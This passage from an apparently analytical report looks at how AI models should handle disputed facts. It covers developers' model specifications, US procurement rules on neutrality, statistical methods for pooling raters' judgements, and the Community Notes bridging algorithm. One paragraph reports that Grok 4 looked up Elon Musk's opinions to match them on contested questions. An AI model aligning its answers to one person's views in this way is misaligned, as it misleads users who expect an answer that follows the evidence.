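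Adding the true proportions may not be enough to prevent the mistake. Derek Koehler (2016) showed people how many economists on a panel had agreed or disagreed with a claim. Some participants also read one comment from each side. These participants found it harder to tell issues on which the economists largely agreed from issues on which they were split, even though they had seen the numbers, apparently because reading one comment per side made the sides feel equal.

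If a model answers, "Some experts believe that sugar makes children hyperactive, while others disagree," every word might be true, but a parent would still get the wrong idea. A better answer would be: "Probably not. Trials in which nobody knew who had eaten sugar found no effect on behaviour, though they can't rule out a small one. Many parents believe otherwise, perhaps because children often eat sugar at exciting events." This answer opens with the verdict and describes the evidence for it, while also acknowledging that many parents disagree and suggesting why.

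A good answer distinguishes between how strong the evidence is, how informed people divide, and how the public divides. False balance treats these as interchangeable. A 60–40 split among raters doesn't justify giving one side 60% of the words. If two review panels really are split, an evenly divided answer is accurate, and favoring one side would be wrong. When experts agree but new trials point the other way, as with ulcers in the late 1980s, a good answer gives the consensus and mentions the trials.

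### What OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have committed to

OpenAI's current policy is the Model Spec of October 29, 2026, which the company reorganised around five values, including honesty and transparency. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI removed most of its detailed style guidance but still requires the model to approach questions objectively. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular point of view, but the model should not adopt one merely because it thinks the user wants to hear it.

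*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes an example from the new version of the spec. A user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision on how far courts should defer to government agencies. The good answer explains the decision and gives the arguments of supporters and critics, while the bad one opens by complaining about the court's conservative majority. The example clearly rules out silently defaulting to the user's view. But the case is easy because the answers differ mainly in slant, and it doesn't cover what the model should do when a user's party is wrong about a fact. Mowshowitz complains more broadly that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little help with difficult cases.

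OpenAI lets users change what the model tracks if they do so openly. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. A user who wants a different factual stance has to ask for it, which keeps the change visible. OpenAI also promises never to use its own hidden instructions in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity on purpose, which is a limited check on its role in weighing evidence.

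The October 2025 version has the most specific wording on disputed facts. OpenAI told its models to answer factual questions using reliable sources and to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. Where a topic has several perspectives, they were to give each one attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". The first instruction uses evidence as the target. The second combines evidence with consensus, but it doesn't cover cases where the two conflict, as they do for sugar, or specify whose acceptance counts. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a later revision, in August, to the guidance on questions that rest on false or unsupported premises, so the company's policy in this area is still changing.

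Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, comes closer to making evidence alone the target. Anthropic wants Claude's confidence to follow evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with official scientific or government bodies. Claude may disagree with experts when it has good reason to. Anthropic considers it dishonest to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy, and calls this "epistemic cowardice". It asks for more restraint on questions of value, where Claude should by default keep its opinions on issues such as abortion to itself and be wary of promoting its own views because it talks with so many people.

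Anthropic and OpenAI also treat requests for one-sided content differently. Claude can write a persuasive essay for a false position, because both Claude and the user know that the essay doesn't express Claude's own view. Its honesty rules still apply to anything it sincerely asserts. A company that builds a product on Claude can turn off balanced perspectives, for instance to provide debate practice, but can't have Claude deceive users with false information.

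Consensus still matters when Claude decides whether to present several sides, because Anthropic asks it to do so where there is a "lack of empirical or moral consensus". The constitution doesn't specify whose consensus counts, or what Claude should do when its own reading of the evidence is clear but experts are divided. Elga and Kelly would give different advice in that case.

In November 2025, Anthropic published a test of political even-handedness. Researchers gave models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with each pair asking for help from opposite political positions. An AI grader judged whether the two answers showed equal depth, engagement and quality of argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%. The test is good at finding models that write three careful paragraphs for one side and a few lines for the other, but it doesn't measure accuracy. An honest model might have less to offer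 when one request rests on much weaker evidence, and it could lose points as a result.

OpenAI's measures of political bias have the same limitation. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* lists the five things that the company measures: expressing political opinions, echoing the user's political language, covering one side more than the other, dismissing the user's view, and refusing to engage. As the article points out, none of these checks whether an answer is accurate. A model could pass all five and be wrong about the facts. (A later section covers the evidence that training for truthfulness can itself shift a model's political lean.)

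xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, has described its aim as AI that is maximally truth-seeking. Taken literally, that is the evidence target with no allowance for consensus or for the user's opinions. In instructions that it published in 2025, xAI told Grok to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question and to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. The slogan leaves open who weighs those sources. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering contested questions. xAI explained that the model, when asked what it thought, had looked for the views of the company or its founder so as to match them. The company then changed the instructions to call for independent analysis. A stated aim of seeking truth had not prevented the model from tracking one person's views.

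None of these policies guarantees how a model will behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not fully follow the new Model Spec (CNA, *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*). *SpecEval* (2025) describes significant gaps between developers' written specifications and their models' behavior.

### The US rules on truth-seeking and neutrality

The US government has made two of these ideas conditions for selling to federal agencies. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on July 23, 2025. In December, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, followed with memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum directs agencies to write two principles into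 their contracts for large language models.

The first principle, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. This makes evidence the target. The second, ideological neutrality, bars models from manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". It also bars developers from intentionally building in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. This exception gives users a choice of viewpoint much like the one OpenAI allows.

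The two principles are compatible as written. One covers facts and the other covers judgements, so an accurate answer does not breach neutrality just because it pleases one party. It is harder to decide which claims are facts and which are judgements. One camp can see a claim about vaccine safety or the effects of immigration as a finding while the other sees it as dogma, and neither principle gives a way to settle that. The executive order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma, so the government, as a buyer, has its own views about what counts as one.

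Vought relies mostly on paperwork to check whether vendors follow the principles. Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model, resources for users and a way to report outputs that break the principles. Agencies can ask for more, including the hidden instructions that govern answers when reliable information is contradictory, the results of bias tests with paired political prompts, and accuracy scores. But there is no shared set of correct answers for scoring disputed questions. Since equal treatment is easier to demonstrate than accuracy on a disputed fact, a cautious vendor could favour false balance, even though the truth-seeking principle should rule it out.

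The rules cover models that agencies buy, not the chatbots companies offer to the public. National security systems are exempt, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procurement policies. They should add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before using an option to extend one.

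The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) puts this into practice by requiring contracting officers, since May 8, 2026, to include a clause on the two principles in new contracts where AI is a main part of the purchase. Compliance is a condition of payment, and a breach can end the contract. The department has so far left out its management and operating contracts, citing the complexity of applying the policy to research. M-26-04 expires on December 11, 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

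## Combining factual judgements from raters who disagree

A developer who wants a model's answers to follow the evidence often has to start with people's opinions about that evidence. In the running example, 60 of 100 raters chose A, which is false, and 40 chose B, which is true, so a majority vote gives the wrong answer. Other ways of combining the same 100 choices can give the right answer, but each depends on an assumption about how raters make mistakes.

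### When a majority is more accurate than its members

The classic argument for counting votes comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who published it in 1785. Take a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and an odd number of raters, n. Each rater has the same probability p of being right, and whether one rater is right has no bearing on whether another is. The probability that the majority is right is then

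P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k raters out of n. Each term is the chance that exactly k raters are right. With three raters who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time.

| Number of raters | Majority right if each rater is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each rater is right 45% of the time |
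|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 3 | 65% | 43% |
| 11 | 75% | 37% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% |

Condorcet's jury theorem states that if each voter's probability p of being right is above one half, a larger group is always more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin slightly biased towards the truth, where the bias is almost sure to show after enough tosses.

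If p is below one half, the same arithmetic makes larger groups less accurate. This could easily happen with a popular misconception. On the sugar question, 42% of the 78 raters left after the checks were right, so hiring more raters like them would have made a majority for the false answer more likely.

Pooling also helps little on questions that nearly everyone gets right. According to the formula, a group of 11 is more accurate than a single rater by 15 percentage points when p is 60%, 22 points when it is 70%, and 10 when it is 90%. *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad*, a study of people judging whether two photographs show the same stranger, found the biggest gains on items that individuals got right about 70% of the time, though the pattern was less clear in its first experiment.

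### When raters share their mistakes

Independence is the harder condition to meet. Raters who never see each other's answers can still make the same mistakes because they have read the same newspapers or learned the same thing at school. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these influences common causes. If one rater is wrong, it is more likely that the shared evidence was misleading and that other raters are wrong too.

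Suppose 101 raters answer many questions. On 70% of the questions, the evidence they have all seen points to the right answer, and each rater is right 75% of the time. On the other 30%, the evidence is misleading, and each rater is right only 25% of the time. Each rater is still right 60% of the time overall, as in the table. But the majority is nearly always right on the first group of questions and nearly always wrong on the second, so it is right about 70% of the time instead of 98%, and adding more raters would not improve this.

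A standard formula from survey statistics expresses this loss as an effective number of raters:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between whether one rater is right and whether another is. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. In this example ρ is about 0.22, so the 101 raters are equivalent to between four and five independent ones. A majority of five independent raters, each right 60% of the time, would be right 68% of the time, close to the actual 70%. The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide for majority votes. With a correlation of only 0.1, 100 raters are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and no number of raters is equivalent to more than ten.

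The theorem's independence condition may plausibly hold once the shared evidence is held fixed, because the only errors left are individual slips. But its accuracy condition fails when that evidence is misleading, because most raters are then more likely to be wrong than right. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this the "fundamental tension between independence and competence". It describes a newer version of the theorem, by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, which assumes that errors are independent given the evidence and that the evidence can mislead. In this version, larger groups still do better, but their accuracy levels off at the probability that the evidence is helpful, plus half the probability that it points neither way.

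More votes can't make up for evidence that no rater has seen. Raters could share what they know before voting, but discussion also makes their votes more alike. A later section covers debate.

### Estimating who is reliable without an answer key

Conitzer and colleagues point out that AI training need not follow the democratic rule of treating all voters alike, since some raters may be more experienced and others may be repeating what they heard. They cite work by Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush (1982) on weighted majorities. If raters err independently, the best weight for a rater who is right with probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one 90% rater should outvote two 60% raters.

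To use these weights, the developer has to know how accurate each rater is. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene described a way to estimate this from the raters' answers alone, provided that the same raters answer many questions:

1. *Guess the answers.* For each question, start with the majority's choice.
2. *Estimate each rater's accuracy.* Count how often each rater's answers match the current guesses.
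3. *Guess again.* Combine the votes using those accuracies, which gives a probability for each answer.
4. *Repeat.* Go back to step 2 with the new probabilities, and stop when the numbers settle.

The full method estimates a separate error rate for each possible correct answer. This helps when a rater marks almost every claim as true, because that rater's "true" carries little information but a rare "false" could carry a lot.

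The method works well when errors are independent. Suppose two of five raters are right 90% of the time and the other three 60% of the time. The plain majority is right on about 88% of questions. The two better raters agree with that majority on about 86% of questions, and the others on about 68%. As estimates of accuracy, these figures are off, but they rank the raters correctly. The two better raters now have a combined weight of 3.6, against 2.3 for the other three, so their answer is chosen whenever they agree. The new answers are right about 93% of the time, without an answer key.

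The result is very different when the 100 raters form two camps. Suppose a camp of 60 and a camp of 40 give opposite answers to each of 200 disputed questions. In step 1, the larger camp wins every question. In step 2, its members match the guesses 100% of the time and members of the smaller camp 0% of the time. Step 3 gives the same answers as before, with complete confidence, and the procedure stops. The method now rates the smaller camp as always wrong, so when the 40 choose B, it counts each of their votes as evidence for A, just as strong as a vote for A from the larger camp.

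A second explanation, in which the smaller camp is always right and the larger one always wrong, fits the same data exactly as well. The method's answers match the larger camp's only because it started from the majority's guesses. More questions of the same kind wouldn't help, because the votes can't distinguish the two explanations, so the developer needs information from outside the votes.

### Using anchor questions

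Developers can measure how accurate raters are by including anchor questions, whose answers the developers already know. These work best if raters can't tell them apart from the other questions. For example, the larger camp of raters might get 55% of the anchor questions right and the smaller camp 80%.

The developer might then give all 100 raters their Nitzan–Paroush weights. The 60 votes for A total 60 × ln(55/45), or 12.0, and the 40 votes for B total 40 × ln(80/20), or 55.5. The difference of 43.4 means odds of about seven quintillion to one in favour of B, which is absurd when 60 raters chose A. The odds are so extreme because the calculation assumes that everyone errs independently. Members of a camp who always answer alike provide only one piece of evidence, like the followers of Goldman's guru.

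If each camp counts as a single voice, the odds for B are (80/20) ÷ (55/45), or about 3.3 to 1, which is a probability of 77%. The same figure comes from counting cases. If the two camps' errors are unrelated, out of every 100 anchor questions:

- both camps are right on 44 and both are wrong on 9;
- only the smaller camp is right on 36;
- only the larger camp is right on 11.

The camps disagree on 47, and the smaller one is right on 36 of those, or 77%. A developer can make this count directly, without assuming anything about how the camps' errors are related. (Where the camps agree, they are right on 44 of 53, or 83%. The next section covers bridging, which looks for agreement of this kind.)

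Most real camps count as between one and 100 independent votes. If the correlation within each camp were 0.5, each would count as about two, and B would have a probability of roughly 91%. B is the more likely answer under every assumption, but its probability ranges from 77% to near certainty. A model trained on these votes to be nearly certain of B would be badly calibrated.

The estimate also needs enough anchors. With 200, the camps would disagree on about 94, so the 77% estimate would have a range of 68% to 85%. With only 20, they would disagree on about nine, too few for a useful estimate.

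Accuracy on anchor questions may also fail to carry over to the disputed question, which is often harder. *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling* shows that an overall score can mislead. A crowd labelled 198 ultrasound clips for B-lines, bright streaks that can indicate fluid in the lungs, and the researchers pooled the opinions after filtering them for quality. The pooled labels matched a reference standard on 87.9% of the clips, slightly better than the average individual expert. But they matched on 99.3% of clips with no B-lines and only 50% of clips with separate, distinct B-lines, where individual experts averaged 64%.

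Another reason is that raters who answer carefully about chemistry may answer out of loyalty to their camp when the subject is immigration. If the smaller camp's accuracy fell to 50% on such questions while the larger camp's stayed at 55%, the probability of B would drop from 77% to 45%, making A the more likely answer. The answer key could also come from a source that only one camp trusts, in which case the anchors would partly measure trust in that source.

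No choice of anchor questions avoids all these problems. Questions on the disputed subject are the most relevant, but the camps may dispute their answers too. Answers on other subjects are easier to defend, but they are a weaker guide to a rater's accuracy on the disputed one. The best compromise is probably to use questions from the same field that have since been settled, such as forecasts or the results of later trials, as long as the raters answered before the result was known.

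### Weighting raters by reliability during training

In July 2026, Huang, Zong and colleagues applied the Dawid–Skene method to training language models in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They began with MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the two datasets in which several raters judged each pair of answers. Each rater either preferred one answer or called a tie. The method estimates each rater's reliability and each pair's most probable label, then drops the pairs labelled as ties.

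It then gives more weight to the remaining pairs on which reliable raters agree. If H is the entropy of the reliability-weighted split, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even one, the weight is

weight = ½ × (tanh((1 − H) / λ) + 1)

where λ controls how sharply the weight rises with agreement. With λ set to 1, a unanimous pair gets 0.88 and an evenly divided pair gets 0.50. A 60–40 split among equally reliable raters gets 0.51, so it still has more than half the influence of a unanimous pair.

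Simple averaging labelled 12% of the pairs in each dataset as ties. Estimating reliability raised that share to 29% in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2, so it discarded many pairs that would otherwise have trained the model to firmly prefer one response.

Huang and colleagues trained two small models, with seven and eight billion parameters, using direct preference optimisation (DPO) and two related methods. DPO adjusts a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without fitting a separate reward model. They measured how often an AI judge preferred the new models' answers to those of older GPT-4 models. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the win rate of the Llama model trained on MultiPref with DPO rose from 43.7% to 46.6% when they used both agreement weights and reliability estimates. The rate was 45.4% without the agreement weights and 42.5% without the reliability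 estimates, so the estimates accounted for most of the improvement. Win rates also rose in most other comparisons, sometimes by much more, but fell slightly in a few.

The judge compared the answers' overall quality, so none of this tests whether they became more accurate. The reliability scores don't measure accuracy either, only how well a rater fits the pattern in everyone's votes. Huang and colleagues found that the lowest scores in MultiPref mostly belonged to people who had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so the team used each judgement's position in the list as a stand-in for the rater's identity.

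When raters form two opposed camps, the method could make matters worse. Once it had labelled the 60 raters who chose the false answer reliable and the other 40 unreliable, it would treat a 60–40 split as almost unanimous and give the false answer nearly full weight. Estimating reliability from anchor questions would avoid this and leave the rest of the method unchanged.

### Choosing the answer that is more popular than people expect

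Dawid–Skene and anchor questions need raters to answer many questions. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a rule that works on a single question. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how others will answer. The rule selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one whose actual share of the votes is higher than its average predicted share.

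Their best-known example asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but according to RetailWire, only about a third of a group of MIT students correctly answered "no". The students had predicted that just 23% would give that answer. Since "no" was more common than predicted, the rule selects it, even though the majority answered "yes".

Students who answered "yes" mostly expected others to agree. PsyPost explains that those who knew Harrisburg was the capital also expected most people to say "yes", because they recognised it as a natural mistake. Nearly everyone therefore predicted a large "yes" vote, and the actual vote was smaller than predicted.

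If Philadelphia really were the capital of Pennsylvania, perhaps 90% of students would say so. It isn't, and about 67% do. People who aren't sure whether it is the capital will predict a figure between 67% and 90%, and the average prediction was 77%, so the actual "yes" vote is lower than predicted. In general, an answer gets more votes if it is true than if it is false, so the true answer tends to get more votes than people predict when they are unsure whether it is true.

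Prelec and colleagues prove that the rule finds the best answer under assumptions they consider reasonable, and that choosing the most popular answer or the one given with the most confidence can fail under the same assumptions. MIT News reports that in their experiments, the rule made 22.2% fewer errors than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence.

For the 100 raters, the rule's answer depends on whether the 40 who chose B know that they are in the minority. If the 60 expect 75% of people to choose A, and the 40 recognise A as a common misconception and expect 70%, the average prediction for A is 73%. A gets only 60%, so the rule correctly selects B. But if the members of each camp talk mostly to one another, the 60 might expect 80% to choose A and the 40 only 25%. The average prediction is then 58%, so A does better than predicted and the rule wrongly selects it.

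This is a serious weakness for politically disputed facts, where people often overestimate how many others share their view. The rule can also select a fringe belief that is slightly more common than people realise. If 10% of raters thought the Moon landings were faked and the average prediction was 6%, the rule would select that answer. It also relies on raters making honest predictions. The 60 could all claim to expect no votes for A, which would guarantee that A did better than predicted.

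Raters can manipulate simpler methods as well. Conitzer and colleagues describe a rater who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects the two other raters to give it 6 each. By reporting 0 instead of 3, the rater pulls the average down from 5 to 4. The median stays at 6, so a developer who suspects such behaviour should prefer it.

### Majorities that contradict themselves

Questions of fact are often linked, and combining the votes on each one separately can produce contradictions. Conitzer and colleagues mention a result by Christian List and Philip Pettit (2002) on this problem. Suppose that 100 raters judge three claims about a drug:

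| Raters | The drug lowers blood pressure | If it lowers blood pressure, it prevents strokes | It prevents strokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 33 | Yes | No | No |
| 33 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes (67–33) | Yes (67–33) | No (34–66) |

Each rater is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the first two claims and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A model trained on the majority labels could learn all three verdicts and contradict itself whenever a user asked about the whole argument.

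List and Pettit proved that no rule for combining judgements, whether majority voting or an alternative, can guarantee complete and consistent verdicts while accepting every consistent set of individual judgements, treating all raters equally and handling every claim in the same way. A developer has to give up one of those conditions, and handling every claim in the same way is usually the easiest to give up.

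One method is to have raters vote on the premises of an argument and then work out the conclusion from the results. This can be much more accurate than having them vote on the conclusion directly. Suppose a conclusion follows from two true premises, and 101 independent raters are each right 60% of the time on each premise. If raters accept the conclusion only when they accept both premises, only about 36% of them will accept it (0.6 × 0.6), so a vote on the conclusion will almost always be wrong. Votes on the two premises will both be right about 96% of the time. The method depends on listing the right premises, though, because the list may leave out good reasons raters have for doubting the conclusion.

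Contradictions can also arise when a question has three or more answers. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters, of whom 12 prefer A to B, 13 prefer B to C, and 15 prefer C to A, so every answer loses to another. A reward model still ranks the three answers, because it gives each a single score. Halpern and colleagues explain that it behaves much like a voting rule called the Borda count (a later section covers this).

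### How lay crowds compare with professional fact-checkers

Researchers have used news stories to test how groups of ordinary people judge disputed facts. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) used 207 articles from a set that Facebook's systems had picked out as potentially misleading or widely shared. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article online. 1,128 Americans each rated the accuracy of 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening sentence, taking about 36 seconds per article. The researchers then averaged the ratings within groups that had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

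All three professional fact-checkers put an article in the same category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) only 49% of the time, and their accuracy scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.62. A crowd of eight laypeople who could see the publisher's name had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average score, which was not significantly lower than the correlation among the fact-checkers. A crowd of 22 reached 0.66. Given one article that most of the fact-checkers had called true and one that they hadn't, a crowd of 26 rated the first higher 86% of the time. Ratings from a crowd of ten cost about $0.90 per article.

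This comparison favors the crowd. The 0.62 is the correlation between single fact-checkers, while the crowd was compared with the average of three, which is less noisy. A fourth fact-checker as good as the others should have a correlation of about 0.72 with that average. So a crowd of 22 people who had read two sentences came close to one professional but probably didn't match one, which is still impressive.

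The crowd ranked a true article above an untrue one about 91% of the time when the fact-checkers were unanimous, and about 76% of the time when they were not. The lower figure could mean that the crowd made more mistakes on hard articles, or that the fact-checkers' judgements, which were used to score the crowd, were wrong more often.

Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) got less encouraging results in *Moderating with the Mob*, which used 12,883 ratings of 135 popular stories, collected within 72 hours of publication. Sanderson and Tucker (2021) gave the details in *A Modest Ox*. Crowds that used simple voting matched the fact-checkers' verdict less than 63% of the time, and crowds of people with high political knowledge matched it 64% of the time. Machine learning models that took the crowd's ratings as input reached up to 68%, still below the 72.8% rate at which a single fact-checker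 matched the others.

Sanderson and Tucker point to three differences between the studies. Their stories all came from outlets known for publishing false news, whereas the Facebook articles included some from mainstream outlets. Their stories were also new, so nobody had yet published a correction, and their participants saw the full article instead of the headline. The first two differences fit the jury theorem's weakness, because a new story written to deceive gives all its readers the same misleading evidence, and adding readers doesn't cancel out the errors they share.

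Later studies support both results. In *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents*, Arechar, Allen and colleagues tested headlines about COVID-19. The average of ten people's ratings ranked a true headline above a false one more than 80% of the time in every country, and the average of 15 people's ratings did so more than 90% of the time in almost every country. This held even though participants in India believed the false headlines more than twice as much as those in the United Kingdom. But the researchers had chosen headlines that were clearly true or clearly false, which made them easier to judge than most real disputes. In *Crowdsourced Fact-checking*, La Barbera, Maddalena and colleagues (2024) used a better recruitment platform and redesigned the task, and found much closer agreement with experts than earlier studies had. Some of the errors in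 earlier work may therefore have come from careless participants or confusing instructions.

The most recent test, reported in *Monitoring misinformation, building discernment* (Kruger, Howe and Saletta, 2026), took place during Australia's 2025 election. Ninety trained volunteers collected 592 suspicious posts from their own feeds and judged one another's findings. An independent assessor checked 30 posts that the volunteers had labelled as simply true or false, and agreed with 81% of the labels. But most of the posts were false, so chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement.

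The volunteers' judgements weren't independent either, because volunteers could read earlier assessments before adding their own. About a tenth of the volunteers supplied 70% of the assessments. As a group they leaned left, although Kruger and colleagues had tried to recruit from both sides. The centre-left government was the most common target of the posts they flagged. That might be because many such posts were circulating, or because left-leaning volunteers were quicker to notice them.

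### Whether diverse input is more accurate

Conitzer and colleagues argue that feedback from a wider range of people should generally be more accurate on questions of truth, because a varied group is less likely to miss something important.

Theory supports using varied groups of raters, up to a point. A varied group can be more accurate than a uniform one even if its members are individually less accurate. For example, if 25 raters with similar backgrounds are each right 70% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, they are equivalent to about three independent raters, and their majority would be right about 78% of the time. If 25 more varied raters are each right only 65% of the time but their errors have a correlation of 0.05, they are equivalent to about 11 independent raters, and their majority would be right about 85% of the time.

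That gain comes entirely from the lower correlation. Recruiting raters of different ages or from different regions won't help if they all learned about the subject from the same source. If the new raters are also less accurate, they can make the group worse, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

The experiments give the claim only modest support. In the Facebook study, people with more political knowledge, people who scored better on a test of analytic thinking, and Democrats all agreed more with the fact-checkers. But when Allen and colleagues built crowds of 26 from only one of these groups, none did significantly better than the politically balanced crowd. Including the less accurate participants did little harm, because their errors mostly cancelled out. But it didn't clearly help either, and the selected crowds needed only about half as many people to match the professionals'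 level of agreement with each other. In Godel and colleagues' study of fresh stories, the crowds with high political knowledge did best.

Balancing raters politically cancels bias only if the two sides lean in opposite directions by similar amounts. It doesn't correct mistakes that both sides make, such as the belief about sugar. Allen and colleagues also point out that the two main American parties are about the same size. Where one group is much larger, averaging could let the majority certify false claims about a minority.

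Conitzer and colleagues are therefore right about raters who bring different information and do better than chance, but demographic variety doesn't guarantee either. A developer can check both on anchor questions by measuring how often each rater is right and how often pairs of raters make the same mistake. If adding a new group of raters makes shared mistakes less common without lowering accuracy by much, its members are worth hiring even if more accurate people are available.

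## Rewarding agreement between opposed groups: Community Notes

An answer that two opposed camps of raters agree on can deserve more trust than an answer from one camp alone, as in the last section's example with anchor questions. Bridging applies this idea in a scoring rule that rewards content approved by people who usually disagree.

The biggest test of bridging is Community Notes, which X (formerly Twitter) started in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short, sourced corrections to posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. If raters with different viewpoints approve of a note, X shows it to everyone beneath the post. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since built similar systems. AI models wrote more than half of the notes that X showed in June 2026, and the company trained one of those models on the volunteers'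 ratings.

### How X scores a note

X counts a "helpful" rating as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, explain that the algorithm models each rating as a sum:

rating = general level + rater term + note term + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint) + noise

The general level is how generous raters are overall, and the rater term is how much more or less generous a particular rater is than that. The product of the two viewpoints is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean in opposite directions. The note term is the helpfulness that remains after the other three terms are accounted for, and X uses it to decide whether to show the note. The threshold in X's guide to the algorithm has long been 0.40.

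The algorithm infers raters' viewpoints from how they rated earlier notes, without anyone labeling them as left or right. But Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, say that these viewpoints correlate closely with political ideology.

Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 20 have a viewpoint of −1. All are equally generous, so every rater term is zero, and the general level is 0.20. They rate two notes:

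| | Average from the 80 | Average from the 20 | Average from all 100 | Note viewpoint | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note loved by one side | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Note moderately liked by both | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.50 |

Only a note term of 0.30 and a viewpoint of 0.40 fit both camps' ratings of the first note, since 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.90 for one camp and 0.20 + 0.30 − 0.40 = 0.10 for the other. The first note has the higher average rating, but only the second clears the bar. Adding more raters to the larger camp would raise the first note's average without raising its note term.

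The algorithm also penalises large terms, some more than others. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) gives the penalty weights as 0.15 for note and rater terms and 0.03 for viewpoints. The difference matters when only one camp has rated a note. If only the 80 had rated the first note, their average would be 0.70 above the general level, and either quality or viewpoint could explain it. The fit with the smallest total penalty makes the note's viewpoint about 0.58 and its note term about 0.12, a ratio of five to one. The note then stays far below the bar until the other camp rates it.

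The penalty also holds back notes with few ratings. Goyal and colleagues approximate the note term by subtracting the other terms from each rating, adding up the results, and dividing by the number of ratings plus a constant. If the constant were 2, the second note would score 0.36 after five ratings, 0.42 after ten and 0.49 after 100. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), by the Community Notes team at X, puts the effective minimum for display at ten ratings.

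This formula is still at the core of the system. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) used it in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* when they ran X's published code on data up to May 2026. X has added filters around the formula. Purnell (2026), in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, describes one that holds back a note if its early ratings split sharply by viewpoint, even if most of them are favourable. The note keeps the status "needs more ratings", so it can still be accepted if it gains support from the other side.

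### AI writers that learn from the ratings

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), written partly by X staff, proposes letting AI models write notes while people alone decide which ones to show. It also proposes training the models on the results, a method it calls reinforcement learning from community feedback. Developers would first train a reward model to predict how several types of rater would rate a draft. They would then calculate the note term those ratings would produce and use it as the reward. In the example above, this reward would favour the second note, even though the first has higher average approval.

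X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. Three studies have since compared how often X shows notes by AI models and by people:

| Study and notes compared | AI-written notes shown | Human-written notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| Purnell: all notes, September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues: all notes, February to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Li and Bakker: one AI writer and people on the same posts, November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |

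AI-written notes do better than human-written ones overall, but worse when both are about the same posts. So part of their overall lead probably comes from being written about posts where any kind of note does well. AI models can only write about posts that users have questioned or flagged, while people can write about any post.

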